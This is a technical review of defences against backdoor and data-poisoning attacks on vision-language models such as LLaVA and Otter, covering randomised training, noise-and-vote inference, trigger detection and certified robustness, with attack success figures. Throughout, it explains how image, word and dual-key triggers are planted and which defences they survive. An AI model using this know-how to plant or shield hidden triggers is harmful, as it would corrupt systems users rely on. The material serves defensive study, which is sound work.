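| Trigger | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 98.9% | 48.7% |
| Blended pattern | 98.5% | 58.6% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 98.9% | 38.7% |
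| Slight warping of the image | 96.7% | 45.8% |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 98.1% | 27.1% |
| Dual-key trigger | 98.9% | 30.7% |

With the defence in place, attacks on two other models, Otter and BLIP-2, succeeded between 30.6% and 60.4% of the time. On images without a trigger, the defence reduced OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score from 98.9 to 89.4 on COCO and from 86.6 to 78.5 on Flickr30k. This is a substantial loss in caption quality, given that attacks using a visible patch still succeed about half the time.

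The random blocks can't be lowering the attack success rate mainly by hiding the trigger. If a square block is placed at random on an image 224 pixels wide with a 16-pixel-wide patch in the middle, the smallest block would cover the whole patch about 0.1% of the time, and the largest about 4%. Fang and colleagues tested each penalty against the visible patch, and their results suggest that most of the effect comes from comparing the two versions. Keeping the features similar reduced the attack success rate from 98.1% to 65.6%, while penalising similar outputs brought it to 53.7% and the entropy term to 48.7%.

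### When the trigger word survives

Damaging an image trigger helps little if the model has learned to rely on a trigger word. *BackdoorVLM* poisoned 1% of the data used to train LLaVA-1.5, so that a dual-key trigger, combining an image trigger with a word, would make the model describe a completely different picture. The attack succeeded 98.4% of the time with both halves present, 97.0% with the word alone, and 8.8% with the image trigger alone.

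Suppose a random change to the test image destroys the image trigger with probability $d$ and leaves the word alone. The expected attack success rate is then

$$(1-d)A_{\text{both}} + d\,A_{\text{text}}.$$

Even if the change always destroyed the image trigger, the LLaVA backdoor would still work 97.0% of the time. In the best dual-key model of Walmer and colleagues, the word alone worked 1.1% of the time, so the same change would almost completely stop the attack. The defender doesn't know in advance which kind of backdoor the model has.

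Perturbing only the training images can make matters worse. If 300 poisoned examples were split equally, as in Walmer and colleagues' attack, 100 would contain both the trigger patch and the trigger word, 100 only the patch and 100 only the word. Suppose random changes destroy half of the patches and the model trains on the altered images with their original recorded answers. Then 50 examples that had both triggers would pair the word alone with the attacker's answer, "wallet". A third of the 150 examples with only the word would now have that answer, where previously none did. This would weaken the effect of the examples that teach the model to require both triggers.

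RobustIT avoids this weakness by changing the text as well, and it works better against dual-key triggers. On Otter, it reduced the success rate of Walmer and colleagues' attack from 99.0% to 0.1% on Flickr30k and from 98.6% to 0.92% on COCO. The COCO result is about as low as it could be, since defended models trained without poison produced the target output 1.0% of the time. With Fang and colleagues' method, which changes only the image, the dual-key attack on Otter still succeeded 35.3% of the time on COCO.

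This is not a fair comparison, because Fang and colleagues poisoned five times as large a share of the data and used different fine-tuning data. They compared their method with three older defences but not with RobustIT. Xun and colleagues didn't test text and image changes separately, so their result doesn't prove that word dropout made the difference.

An image-only method weakened the dual-key trigger more than it weakened a visible patch, which may seem odd. One possible explanation is that the models needed the image half of the trigger. Another is that the penalty on constant answers also works against words. If the word "consider" alone produces "banana", it will do so for both versions of the image, and the penalty will apply even though the text never changed. Separate success rates for the word, the image trigger and both together would help to decide between these explanations,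 but neither team reports them. Neither team tested a text-only trigger either. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more testing on triggers that combine image and text.

### Replacing implausible answers

A defence that changes the answer itself could break both kinds of trigger at once. Sabolić, Oršić and colleagues (2026) propose such a defence for generative models, *BYORn* ("Bootstrap Your Own Responses"). They observe that an attacker's answer often makes little sense for the image and question it accompanies. During fine-tuning, BYORn uses a pretrained model to identify such answers and replaces them with answers that the model generates.

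If the training data gives "wallet" as the answer to a question about the colour of a red kettle in a photograph, the method might replace it with "red". The model then learns that "red" is correct even when the trigger patch, the trigger word or both are present. The trigger's position matters less than it does for a method that perturbs inputs, because none of these examples contain the attacker's answer.

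BYORn is further from randomised response than the other three methods. It replaces answers that fail a plausibility test rather than answers picked at random, so clean answers that pass stay intact. Any randomness comes from how the model generates the replacement. In this respect, BYORn resembles the shortlist method of Ghazi and colleagues when the shortlist contains a single label.

The procedure's training gradient matches that of an estimated upper bound on the model's average loss over clean data. Reducing this bound should help the model learn the clean task from partly poisoned data, but does not guarantee that a particular trigger will fail.

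Sabolić and colleagues report that BYORn consistently improved robustness while preserving performance on clean tasks, and that it balanced the two better than earlier defences. It scored 90.9 CIDEr on COCO and 62 on Flickr30k, and correctly answered 88.9% of the school science questions in ScienceQA.

Like the shortlist method, BYORn needs a model that has not already learned the backdoor. It can also treat unpoisoned answers as wrong when the model lacks specialist knowledge. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on unusual scans because its existing answers are poor. Replacing the doctors' answers with the model's own would then remove the information the hospital wanted to teach it.

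An attacker can also choose plausible answers, as they might in response to a shortlist. An advertisement at the end of an otherwise correct caption may be especially hard to reject. Sabolić and colleagues tested BYORn against adaptive attacks designed to get around it and found that it remained effective. *Phantasia* (2026) makes a backdoored model answer a question of the attacker's choosing about the actual image. Such attacks more strongly challenge the assumption that poisoned answers look out of place.

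## Can random changes to an input at inference disable a trigger?

At inference, a defender can randomly change images and questions to disable a trigger or to detect one. To disable it, the defender makes several noisy copies of an input, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. Detection is possible because, when the trigger is present, a backdoored model often gives the same answer however much the rest of the input changes.

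The experiments on these methods use loose random perturbation, and some of the most effective defences at inference involve no randomness at all.

### Voting over noisy copies

Suppose a defender makes copies of an input with noise added to both the image and the question, and each half of a trigger independently survives in a given copy with probability 0.6. These figures and those in the table are illustrative, not experimental results. A trigger in only one input survives in 60% of the copies. A dual-key trigger works only if both halves survive, which happens in $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of them. If either half is enough, the trigger fails only when the noise destroys both, so it works in $1 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 84\%$ of the copies.

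The table gives the chance that the target output wins the vote, assuming that all copies without a working trigger agree on the right answer. The last column gives the survival probability that each half of the trigger must stay below for a vote over many copies to defeat the attack.

| Where the trigger must be | Copies in which it works | Target wins, 11 copies | Target wins, 101 copies | Each half must survive less than |
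|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 60% | 75% | 98% | 50% of the time |
| Both inputs | 36% | 17% | 0.2% | 71% of the time |
| Either input | 84% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 29% of the time |

At this noise level, a majority vote defeats only the dual-key trigger. Adding copies makes the more likely output more likely to win the vote. With a one-input trigger, a single noisy copy would give the target output 60% of the time, so a majority vote would give it more often and be a worse defence.

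Even the dual-key result depends on the other copies agreeing. Let $s$ be the share of copies in which the trigger works, and $a$ the share of the remaining copies that give the most common honest answer. That answer wins if

$$a(1-s) > s, \quad\text{or}\quad a > \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

For $s = 0.36$, $a$ must exceed 56%. Suppose that, out of 100 copies, the model answers "wallet" for 36, "red" for 30, "orange" for 20 and "brown" for 14. The attacker wins, although the noise broke the trigger in 64 copies. For $s = 0.6$, the formula requires $a$ to exceed 150%, which is impossible.

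The defender also has to perturb both inputs. If the defender leaves the question unchanged, a dual-key trigger works in 60% of the copies and a trigger that either input can carry works in all of them, so the vote defeats neither.

A less obvious assumption is that the trigger's survival varies from copy to copy. An average of 36% could also mean that the trigger always survives in 36% of photographs and never in the others. Voting would then leave the attack success rate at 36%, however many copies the defender made. Most experiments report only the average, which doesn't distinguish the two cases. (Under stricter conditions, a vote can also support a certificate.)

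### What noise does to real triggers

Written answers rarely match word for word, so a vote on them requires grouping similar ones. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) runs a model on the original image and nine copies with added Gaussian noise. It turns the ten answers into embeddings, divides these into two clusters, and returns the answer closest to the centre of the larger cluster. It leaves the question unchanged because altering it severely reduced performance.

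The test used an adversarial image optimised to make an ordinary model comply with harmful requests, not a backdoor. The defence reduced the share of requests that LLaVA-1.5 complied with from 41.4% to 23.5%, and the share for Qwen2.5-VL from 3.5% to 1.8%. On a smaller set of requests, a noise level of 0.1 reduced the attack's success rate from 58.8% to 30.9%, and a level of 0.3 reduced it to about 26%. Stronger noise brought no consistent gain.

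The results show that noise and voting can work with free-text answers, but they are weak evidence about backdoors. An adversarial image exploits an unmodified model through finely tuned pixel values, which noise can easily disrupt. But if a backdoor trigger still works in most of the noisy copies, the larger cluster will contain the attacker's answer.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, tested pixel changes on actual backdoors. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and gave the model one altered version of each test image, with no vote across several versions. Two of the methods go beyond simple changes. SampDetox adds noise and then removes it, and ZIP blurs the image and rebuilds it with an image generator. The table gives attack success rates for question answering (on the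 VQAv2 dataset) and captioning (on COCO).

| Change to the image | Patch, questions | Patch, captions | Blended pattern, questions | Blended pattern, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Blur | 100% | 84.8% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Spatial transformation | 82.8% | 31.3% | 97.7% | 87.5% |
| SampDetox | 94.5% | 40.6% | 98.8% | 90.2% |
| ZIP | 80.5% | 34.3% | 84.8% | 65.2% |

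Taking a vote across altered copies of each image would probably have made the attack succeed more often in question answering, since every trigger in the table survived at least 80% of the time. A vote might have helped against the patch trigger in captioning, where three methods left the success rate between 31% and 41%, but only if the trigger survived in some copies of an image and not in others. Pixel changes worked best against a trigger that slightly warps the image. ZIP reduced that attack's success rate from 100% to 7.0% in question answering and from 98.8% to 5.9% in captioning.

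Altering an image can also produce the target output when there is no trigger. In a captioning test on another dataset, Flickr8k, a spatial transformation reduced the success of an invisible trigger from 92.1% to 8.2%, but the CIDEr score on clean images fell from 131.5 to 72.4. When Zhang and colleagues examined such losses, they found that the model often gave the attacker's phrase on clean images. If the output were chosen by a vote across altered copies of an image, the copies that produced this phrase would add votes for the attacker's output.

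Noise appears more promising when the backdoor is in the image encoder. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) introduces BadVision, an attack that changes only the encoder. A subtle trigger makes the encoder represent one picture as another that the attacker has chosen, so the unmodified language model describes the wrong picture. The attack succeeded over 99% of the time, raised errors in visual understanding by a relative 77.6%, and escaped existing detection methods.

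In the master's thesis *A noise-based defense for stealthy backdoor attacks in large vision-language models*, Donohue (2026) added small random changes to images before they reached a backdoored image encoder. Donohue compared several kinds of change, including Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (isolated black and white pixels), low-frequency noise, occlusion, scaling and rotation. Pixel-level noise significantly lowered the attack's success and moved the image's embedding away from the attacker's target. Geometric and channel-based changes had little effect, which Donohue takes as a sign that the trigger depends on fragile statistical patterns in the pixels.

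The trigger's faintness can't be the whole explanation, because an invisible trigger still succeeded 98.1% of the time on the questions after SampDetox in Zhang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA. The location of the backdoor may also matter. The LLaVA models had a clean encoder and a poisoned adapter, whereas BadVision poisons the encoder. Zhang and colleagues also trained CLIP from scratch on poisoned data and found that pixel changes weakened its backdoor far more than one in LLaVA. A fair test would be to plant the same trigger in the encoder of one model and the adapter of another, then apply the same noise to both.

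### Detecting answers that change too little

A trigger that survives noise too well to be defeated by a vote may be easy to detect. Voting should use changes mild enough to preserve the model's answers to clean inputs, but detection should use changes strong enough to alter those answers, so that only the attacker's answer stays constant.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, introduced this idea for image classifiers. They blend an incoming image with $N$ randomly chosen clean images and compute the average entropy of the model's predictions,

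$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j} p_{nj}\log_2 p_{nj},$$

where $p_{nj}$ is the probability that the model gives class $j$ for blend $n$. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1, while one split 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.08. If the average falls below a threshold, the defender treats the image as triggered.

In one example, a small square in the corner of an image makes a digit classifier predict "7". Blending a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 or a 7 produced varied predictions, but when the square was added to the 8, the model predicted "7" for every blend. The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall. The method needs only the model's predictions and a small set of clean images, but it assumes that the trigger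 works on any image and remains effective after blending.

A generative model has no fixed classes, so *Phantasia* adapts the method by measuring perplexity. For an answer of $T$ tokens to which the model gave probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, this is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right),$$

which is 1 if the model was certain of every token and higher if it was less sure. The adapted method, STRIP-P, runs the model on five perturbed copies of an image and computes how much the perplexity varies. A model reciting the attacker's phrase is about equally confident each time, so a low variance suggests a trigger. This separated nearly all triggered images from clean ones for two existing attacks, AnyDoor and Shadowcast.

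The same researchers' attack does not give a constant answer. If the attacker's hidden question is "What colors are most prominent in this image?", perturbing the picture changes the answer. STRIP-P still detected the attack when the answer had the wrong form, such as "A house" in response to a request for a caption, but failed when the form matched the user's request.

The trigger in this attack is Gaussian noise, which the researchers chose because cameras produce it naturally. A defender who adds Gaussian noise to clean images might therefore activate the backdoor, although the researchers did not test this.

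### Scrambling the question

A defender can also perturb the question instead of the image. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a method called Trap on Text, which replaces every token of the question with a random token from the model's vocabulary. If each draw is uniform, this is randomised response at $\varepsilon = 0$, the extreme case in which nothing of the original remains. The scrambled question serves only as a test, since no model could answer it sensibly.

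The method runs the model on the original question and the scrambled one, with the same image both times. It then makes two comparisons. The first checks whether the two answers share a phrase of at least a set length. If they do, the second compares the average entropy of the token probabilities in the two answers,

$$\left|H(\text{original}) - H(\text{scrambled})\right|,$$

and flags the input as triggered if the difference is below a threshold. An honest model should become less certain when the question turns to nonsense. A model responding to an image trigger should refuse in much the same words, with much the same confidence.

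Rong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5 on two sets of visual questions, one about school science and the other about abstract diagrams. They added a patch or a blended pattern to 10% of the training images and set the answer to "I can't answer this question." Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 91.2% and 100% of the time. Trap on Text reduced this to between 0% and 0.3%, and clean accuracy changed by at most 0.01 percentage points. With ZIP, attacks on the same models still succeeded between 69% and 97% of the time.

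Detection was slightly weaker at a lower poisoning rate. With 1% of the science questions poisoned, the patch still succeeded 4.8% of the time and the blended pattern 1.7%. When the attacker trained the model to vary the wording of its refusals, which should make shared phrases rarer, the defence reduced the success rates from 97.7% to 3.8% for the patch and from 99.3% to 4.5% for the pattern.

These tests suit the method well because the right answer to a science question depends heavily on the question. This may not be true of captions, since a model asked to describe a picture might use similar words even when the request is gibberish. The entropy comparison might still prevent a false alarm, but this needs testing. The method also requires token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide, and it withholds an answer without producing a correct one.

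The main limitation of Trap on Text is that it probably misses text-only triggers and true dual-key triggers. Scrambling the question almost certainly removes a trigger word, so the attacker's answer should disappear and the input should look normal. The method should still catch any trigger that works through the image alone.

Rong and colleagues tested a trigger that combined an image change with the word "banana". The defence lowered its success rate from 32.0% to 4.5% with the patch and from 21.8% to 0.7% with the blended pattern, but the attack was already weak without the defence. If the backdoor had needed the word, scrambling the question should have disabled it and left the defence nothing to detect. The defence stopped most of the successful attacks, which suggests that the backdoor depended mainly on the image. This test is therefore weak evidence about dual-key triggers.

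Blending the image while leaving the question intact could cover more cases. The trigger word would always remain, and a patch often would, so any of the three forms could produce a suspiciously constant answer. *STRIP* and *Phantasia* tested this kind of detection only on image triggers. Blending only the image would also raise false alarms on questions that a model can answer without the picture, such as "What colour is a ripe lemon?"

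BadVision may be hard to detect by scrambling the question, because its language model works normally but receives a representation of the wrong picture. A new question should therefore get a new answer about that picture, and the two answers need not share a phrase.

### Choosing which part to perturb

Random changes mostly affect harmless parts of an image, so some defences choose where to intervene instead. One uses reinforcement learning to train a program to place red masks on an image, with a reward based on how faithfully the resulting caption fits its image. This reduced Shadowcast's success rate on COCO from 96.4% to 5.6%, while performance on ordinary images fell by at most 10%. The training involves trial and error, but the defence does not apply random noise to each input.

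Other defences are based on attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger shifts attention from the question to the image, especially to the parts that contain the trigger. When they spread the attention evenly across the image, the backdoor stopped working even though every pixel of the trigger was still there.

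Their defence, CleanSight, adds up the attention $\alpha_j$ that goes to the image tokens and divides it by the attention that goes to the question:

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{question}} \alpha_j}.$$

CleanSight computes this ratio in several middle layers of the model and compares it with the values for 200 clean examples. If an input differs more than 99% of the clean examples do, CleanSight finds the image tokens that receive the most attention and hides them from the later layers. In the main tests, which covered six attacks and four datasets, attack success never exceeded 4.8%. When 90% of the image tokens were instead removed at random, the patch still worked every time.

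*PurMM*, by Jiang, Liang and colleagues, uses attention in a similar way, but sets the suspicious tokens to zero and runs the model again. In each layer, it groups the image tokens by the attention they receive and marks the group with the highest average. Triggers stand out most in the deeper layers, so the method zeroes only the marked tokens that are at or next to a position marked in those layers. This prevents it from deleting too much of a clean picture.

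The trigger was a black square in the centre of the image, with sides one-sixteenth as long as the image's. On LLaVA-1.5, PurMM reduced the attack's success rate on the science questions from 99.6% to 0.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 84.6%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.4% to 83.9%. Adding two or three triggers to each image, to divide the model's attention, raised the attack's success rate only to 2.9% and 3.6%, respectively.

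As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues zeroed 20% of the image tokens at random, and the attack still succeeded 99.2% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into a grid of 24 by 24 tokens, so the square trigger touches the four tokens in the middle. A random choice of 20% would include all four less than 0.2% of the time, which helps to explain the result.

This doesn't fully explain the result for CleanSight, where removing 90% of tokens at random would remove all four of any given set of four about two-thirds of the time. The patch in that experiment may have covered more than four tokens. CleanSight also removes tokens partway through the model, when other tokens may already carry the trigger's effect.

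Attention was a less reliable guide in InternVL2.5, where PurMM reduced the attack success rate from 97.5% to 8.5% on the science questions, but only from 93.1% to 31.5% on the diagram questions and from 85.5% to 27.3% on captions. Both attention-based defences need access to the model's internal workings. They remove parts of the image, so a trigger word that works on its own would remain in the question.

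## Can randomising both training and inference give a guarantee?

Adding noise during both training and inference can produce a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change as long as the attacker's alterations stay within a stated size. The known certificates that cover a whole backdoor attack hold only for tiny triggers, and none applies to a model that takes both images and text as input.

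### What the guarantee has to compare

A backdoor attacker changes the training data and later the test input. A guarantee about training alone can show that the poisoned examples did not change the prediction for some input, but the trigger might also change the prediction of a cleanly trained model. A guarantee about inference alone applies to the model as trained, so it does not rule out errors the model learned from the poisoned data.

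Write $J(D, x)$ for the prediction on input $x$ by a model trained on dataset $D$. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* defines joint robustness as

$$J(D', x') = J(D, x)$$

for every dataset $D'$ within a distance $R$ of $D$ and every input $x'$ within a distance $\rho$ of $x$. The defender only has the altered pair, but this is enough. If the guarantee holds around the altered pair, any clean pair within those distances gets the same prediction.

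Certificates of this kind usually come from randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input. The proof relies on adding enough noise that many noisy copies of the altered data could equally have come from the clean data, which limits the share of votes the attacker can shift.

### Training and prediction as one function

In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) applied strict randomised response to everything the attacker could alter. They combined the training pixels, training labels and test pixels into one list, and treated training followed by prediction as a single function of that list.

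In each run, they drew new noise, keeping each value with probability $\beta$. They trained a new classifier on the noisy images and labels, then used it to classify the noisy test image. After many runs, they predicted the label with the most votes. They could reuse the trained classifiers for other test images.

The experiment used a training set of only 100 handwritten digits, all 1s or 7s, with every pixel either black or white. With $\beta = 0.9$, each pixel and label is nine times as likely to keep its true value as to flip, so this is randomised response with $\varepsilon = \ln 9$, or about 2.2, for each pixel and label. Each image has 784 pixels, so in a typical run the noise changed about 7,840 training pixels, 10 labels and 78 pixels in each test image.

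With 10,000 two-layer networks, the method had a certified accuracy of 36% against an attacker who alters at most two values. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the prediction is correct and provably cannot change.

The limit of two follows from the privacy bound. Each altered value can multiply the losing label's share of the vote by at most 9. If that share is $s$ and the attacker alters $k$ values, the prediction is safe as long as

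$$9^k s < \tfrac12.$$

For two altered values, $s$ must be below 0.62%, and for three, below 0.0686%. The defender also has to estimate $s$ from a finite number of runs. Even if all 10,000 networks agreed, $s$ could be as high as 0.0691% at the researchers' 99.9% confidence level, so they could not have certified any digit against three altered values. At this noise level, certifying a digit against six would require more than seven million networks, all in agreement.

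Stronger noise would reduce the factor of 9. Keeping each value with probability 0.6 would lower it to 1.5, but then 40% of the labels would be wrong and the networks would agree much less often.

A guarantee that covers two changed values does not cover even the smallest backdoor with a false label, which changes three: one pixel in one training image, that image's label and one pixel in the test image. The 5% patch attack that Razmi and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 changed 40,000 training pixels, 2,500 labels and 16 test pixels. Wang, Cao and colleagues themselves concluded that existing smoothing methods had "limited effectiveness" against backdoors.

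### Measuring the size of a trigger

Counting altered values treats a faint change to a pixel the same as a complete one. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead measures a trigger $\delta$ by its length $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a trigger that turns one black pixel white has length 1, and one that turns a black 4×4 patch white has length 4.

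Their method adds Gaussian noise to the training images, trains a separate model on each noisy copy of the dataset, and takes a vote. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the vote shares of the top two labels, $\sigma$ the noise level and $r$ the number of training images that carry the trigger. The prediction is safe if

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \frac{\sigma\,(z_A - z_B)}{2\sqrt r},$$

where $z_A = \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ and $z_B = \Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ are the points on a standard normal curve that match the two vote shares. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and a vote split 90% to 10%, the right-hand side is $0.64/\sqrt r$. That covers a trigger of length 0.1 in up to 41 images, but not a single black-to-white pixel in one image.

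The researchers tested three triggers of length 0.1: one pixel, four pixels, and a pattern blended over the whole image. They fine-tuned pretrained models on only 60 images for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. ImageNette contains larger photographs in ten classes. The table gives ranges over the three triggers, and its last two columns count only triggered images that had fooled an ordinary model.

| Dataset | Models trained | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, RAB | Accuracy on triggered images, RAB | Certified accuracy on triggered images |
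|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 92.7–92.9% | 92.6% | 39.6–41.2% | 23.1–24.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 59.4–60.5% | 56.7–56.8% | 42.8–42.9% | 24.1–24.5% |
| ImageNette | 200 | 93.0–94.8% | 91.5–91.8% | 29.9–38.6% | 9.2–15.9% |

This is a weaker kind of guarantee than the one for digits, although the percentages look similar to the 36% reported there. It guarantees only that a model trained on images with the trigger classifies a triggered input the same way as a model trained on the same images without it. If the trigger also fools the second model, the certificate still holds. Both models also learn from the same labels, including any that the attacker falsified, and Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover attacks that flip labels. By contrast, the comparison in label differential privacy restores the labels but leaves the triggers in the images.

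### Noise in the weights and the text

Text has no natural equivalent of a faint pixel change, and a user who downloads a pretrained language model cannot add noise to the data its developer used. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds noise to the model's weights. The method limits the size of the weights and adds Gaussian noise to the top ten layers during fine-tuning, then makes 20 noisy copies of the result.

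The method searches each incoming text for the passages whose alteration most changes the model's output, since these may contain a trigger. It then makes 20 copies of the text, randomly inserting, deleting, substituting or swapping words, mostly in those passages, and takes a vote over the model's outputs for the copies. Because a search guides the random changes, this differs from randomised response, which would treat every word alike.

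On film reviews, the average input kept its correct prediction with up to 34.87% of its tokens altered, compared with 27.51% for TextGuard, an earlier certified defence. Many inputs can still be poorly protected despite such an average. With BERT, a small language model, the strongest of three attacks on the same reviews succeeded 45.12% of the time, and clean accuracy was 82.36%. With the much larger LLaMA3-8B, the attack success rate was 26.82% and clean accuracy was 89.83%.

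The proof requires the vote share for the right answer to stay above 50% after subtracting the chance that the random edits miss part of the trigger. If the edits change each trigger token with probability 0.9, they miss part of a four-token trigger 34% of the time. If all twenty copies vote for the right answer, its vote share is at least 86% with 95% confidence, which leaves 52% after the subtraction. For a five-token trigger, the result is 45%, so the proof fails.

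The proof also assumes that the noise in the weights has already made the model answer ordinary inputs as a clean model would. He and colleagues say that a small enough learning rate approximately ensures this, but they do not prove it. The guarantee therefore depends on the defence having already worked against the training half of the attack.

### Combining two sources of noise

If everything is put into one list, the defender has to use the same kind of noise for training and inference. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* (2026) gives a framework that allows a different kind of noise for each and calculates their combined effect from privacy profiles.

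A privacy profile gives, for every $\varepsilon$, the smallest $\delta$ for which a procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private. If $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of its results on two neighbouring inputs, the profile is

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \sup \int \max\big(0,\; p(z) - e^{\varepsilon} q(z)\big)\,dz,$$

where the supremum is over all neighbouring pairs. For one black-or-white pixel kept with probability 0.9, this is $\max(0,\, 0.9 - 0.1e^{\varepsilon})$ when $\varepsilon$ is at least 0. It falls from 0.8 at $\varepsilon = 0$ to 0.63 at 1 and 0.16 at 2, and reaches zero at $\ln 9$. A single pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ is one point on this curve. The whole curve determines how well anyone could tell the clean data from the altered data by looking at the noisy results, which is what a tight certificate needs.

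One of the framework's theorems can be worked by hand. It uses Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training data into $N$ parts by a fixed rule and trains one model on each, much as PATE trains its teachers. Altering an example affects only the model trained on its part, however drastic the alteration. If the attacker alters $R$ examples and the noise at inference has the profile $\delta_b$, the combined profile is

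$$\delta_c(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon).$$

A model picked at random is poisoned with probability at most $R/N$. If it is poisoned, the bound uses the worst-case outcome. Otherwise, the bound depends only on the inference noise.

Suppose there are two classes, 100 parts and 10 altered examples, and the right answer gets 90% of the votes across all models and noisy copies of the test image. In the worst case, the ten poisoned models supplied 10 of those 90 percentage points and now vote the other way. The other 90 models supplied 80 points, so 88.9% of their votes were right. For the right answer to win, their correct votes must now make up more than half of all votes, so at least 55.6% of their votes must stay right after the trigger appears.

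Gaussian noise of level $\sigma$ limits how quickly their share can fall. If the trigger has length $\rho$, a share $p$ can drop no lower than

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right).$$

Setting $p = 0.889$ and requiring a result above 0.556 gives $\rho < (1.22 - 0.14)\sigma = 1.08\sigma$. With no poisoned examples, the limit would be $1.28\sigma$. The next table gives the limit for other numbers of poisoned examples.

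| Altered training examples, out of 100 parts | Longest trigger covered |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1.28\sigma$ |
| 10 | $1.08\sigma$ |
| 20 | $0.83\sigma$ |
| 30 | $0.50\sigma$ |
| 40 | none |

This allows much larger changes to the training data than a count of pixels would, because a completely rewritten image and label count as one alteration. The limit on changes to the test input is still strict. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the level of image noise in one of the paper's MNIST experiments, $1.08\sigma$ is about 0.22, roughly a fifth of a black-to-white change in one pixel. Covering a black-to-white 4×4 patch would require $\sigma$ of about 3.7, and that much noise would hide the image.

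Guaranteeing protection against large attacks also requires splitting the data into many parts. With a 90% vote, the number of altered examples must be less than 40% of the number of parts. Protecting against the 2,500 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 attack would therefore require more than 6,250 models, each trained on fewer than eight images. Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 of 3 million image-caption pairs. Protecting against that attack would require more than 750 models, each trained on fewer than 4,000 pairs, whereas even the smaller RoCLIP experiments trained on 100,000.

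The paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 combined Gaussian noise on the test image with either partitioned training or DP-SGD. They did not use randomised response, but the framework works with any noise that has a known profile, so a defender could include randomised labels.

The experiments started from a network that others had trained on ImageNet, so the certificate covers poison in the fine-tuning data but assumes that the original weights were clean. For a model like LLaVA, which developers assemble from pretrained parts, such a certificate would not cover some of the most likely routes for an attack.

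The paper also corrects an error in an earlier guarantee for DP-SGD. The earlier proof took a limit on the effect of altering one example and applied it to altering several, which can have a larger combined effect. An experiment with a few known triggers would be unlikely to expose such a mistake.

### Certificates for two kinds of input

Work on multimodal certificates has so far addressed altered inputs, not poisoned training. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that generate text, but covers only changes to the image. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* says that certification suits single components, such as an image encoder, and that certifying how a model fuses inputs and generates answers "remains challenging".

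*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies predictions against changes to two inputs at once. The method keeps only a small random sample of each input and takes a vote over the predictions from many such samples. It was tested on recognising emotions from video and sound, and on finding the road in paired colour and depth images, but not on images paired with text.

In the emotion test, each sample kept 5 of 108 video frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. If an attacker alters eight frames of each kind, about 61% of samples contain no altered frame. The other 39% could all switch from the right answer to the runner-up, so the right answer must lead by about 78 percentage points. *MMCert* certified more than 40% of test clips at this level. An older method, which sampled from both inputs as a single pool, certified none. With ten altered frames of each kind, the required lead rises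 to 93 points. A vote over 100 samples cannot establish a lead that large, and certified accuracy fell to zero.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines Gaussian noise on images with random replacement of tokens in the accompanying text. The token replacement is strict randomised response. In the main setting, each token in the noisy part of the text has a 25% chance of being redrawn uniformly from the vocabulary.

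They proved that a defender cannot simply certify the image and the text separately and combine the results. Suppose the right answer has 90% of the vote, and altering either input could reduce that by 30 points. Altering one input would leave 60%, so each certificate holds by itself, but altering both could leave only 30%. Their joint certificate is instead based on the worst combined effect of the two changes.

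The test used LLaVA-Guard, a model that judges whether an image and a text are safe. The researchers selected 400 cases in which each part seemed safe alone but the combination did not, and considered an attacker who adds tokens to the end of the text and slightly changes the image. They certified 38% of cases with three added tokens and an image change of length 0.5, but almost none with five or more tokens. One input took about 500 seconds on an H100, a high-end AI processor.

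An unusually low threshold made these results possible. The filter flags a case if a noisy copy has more than a 0.0046% chance (about one in 22,000) of looking unsafe. This makes it easier to prove that an unsafe case stays flagged, but the filter may also flag harmless cases.

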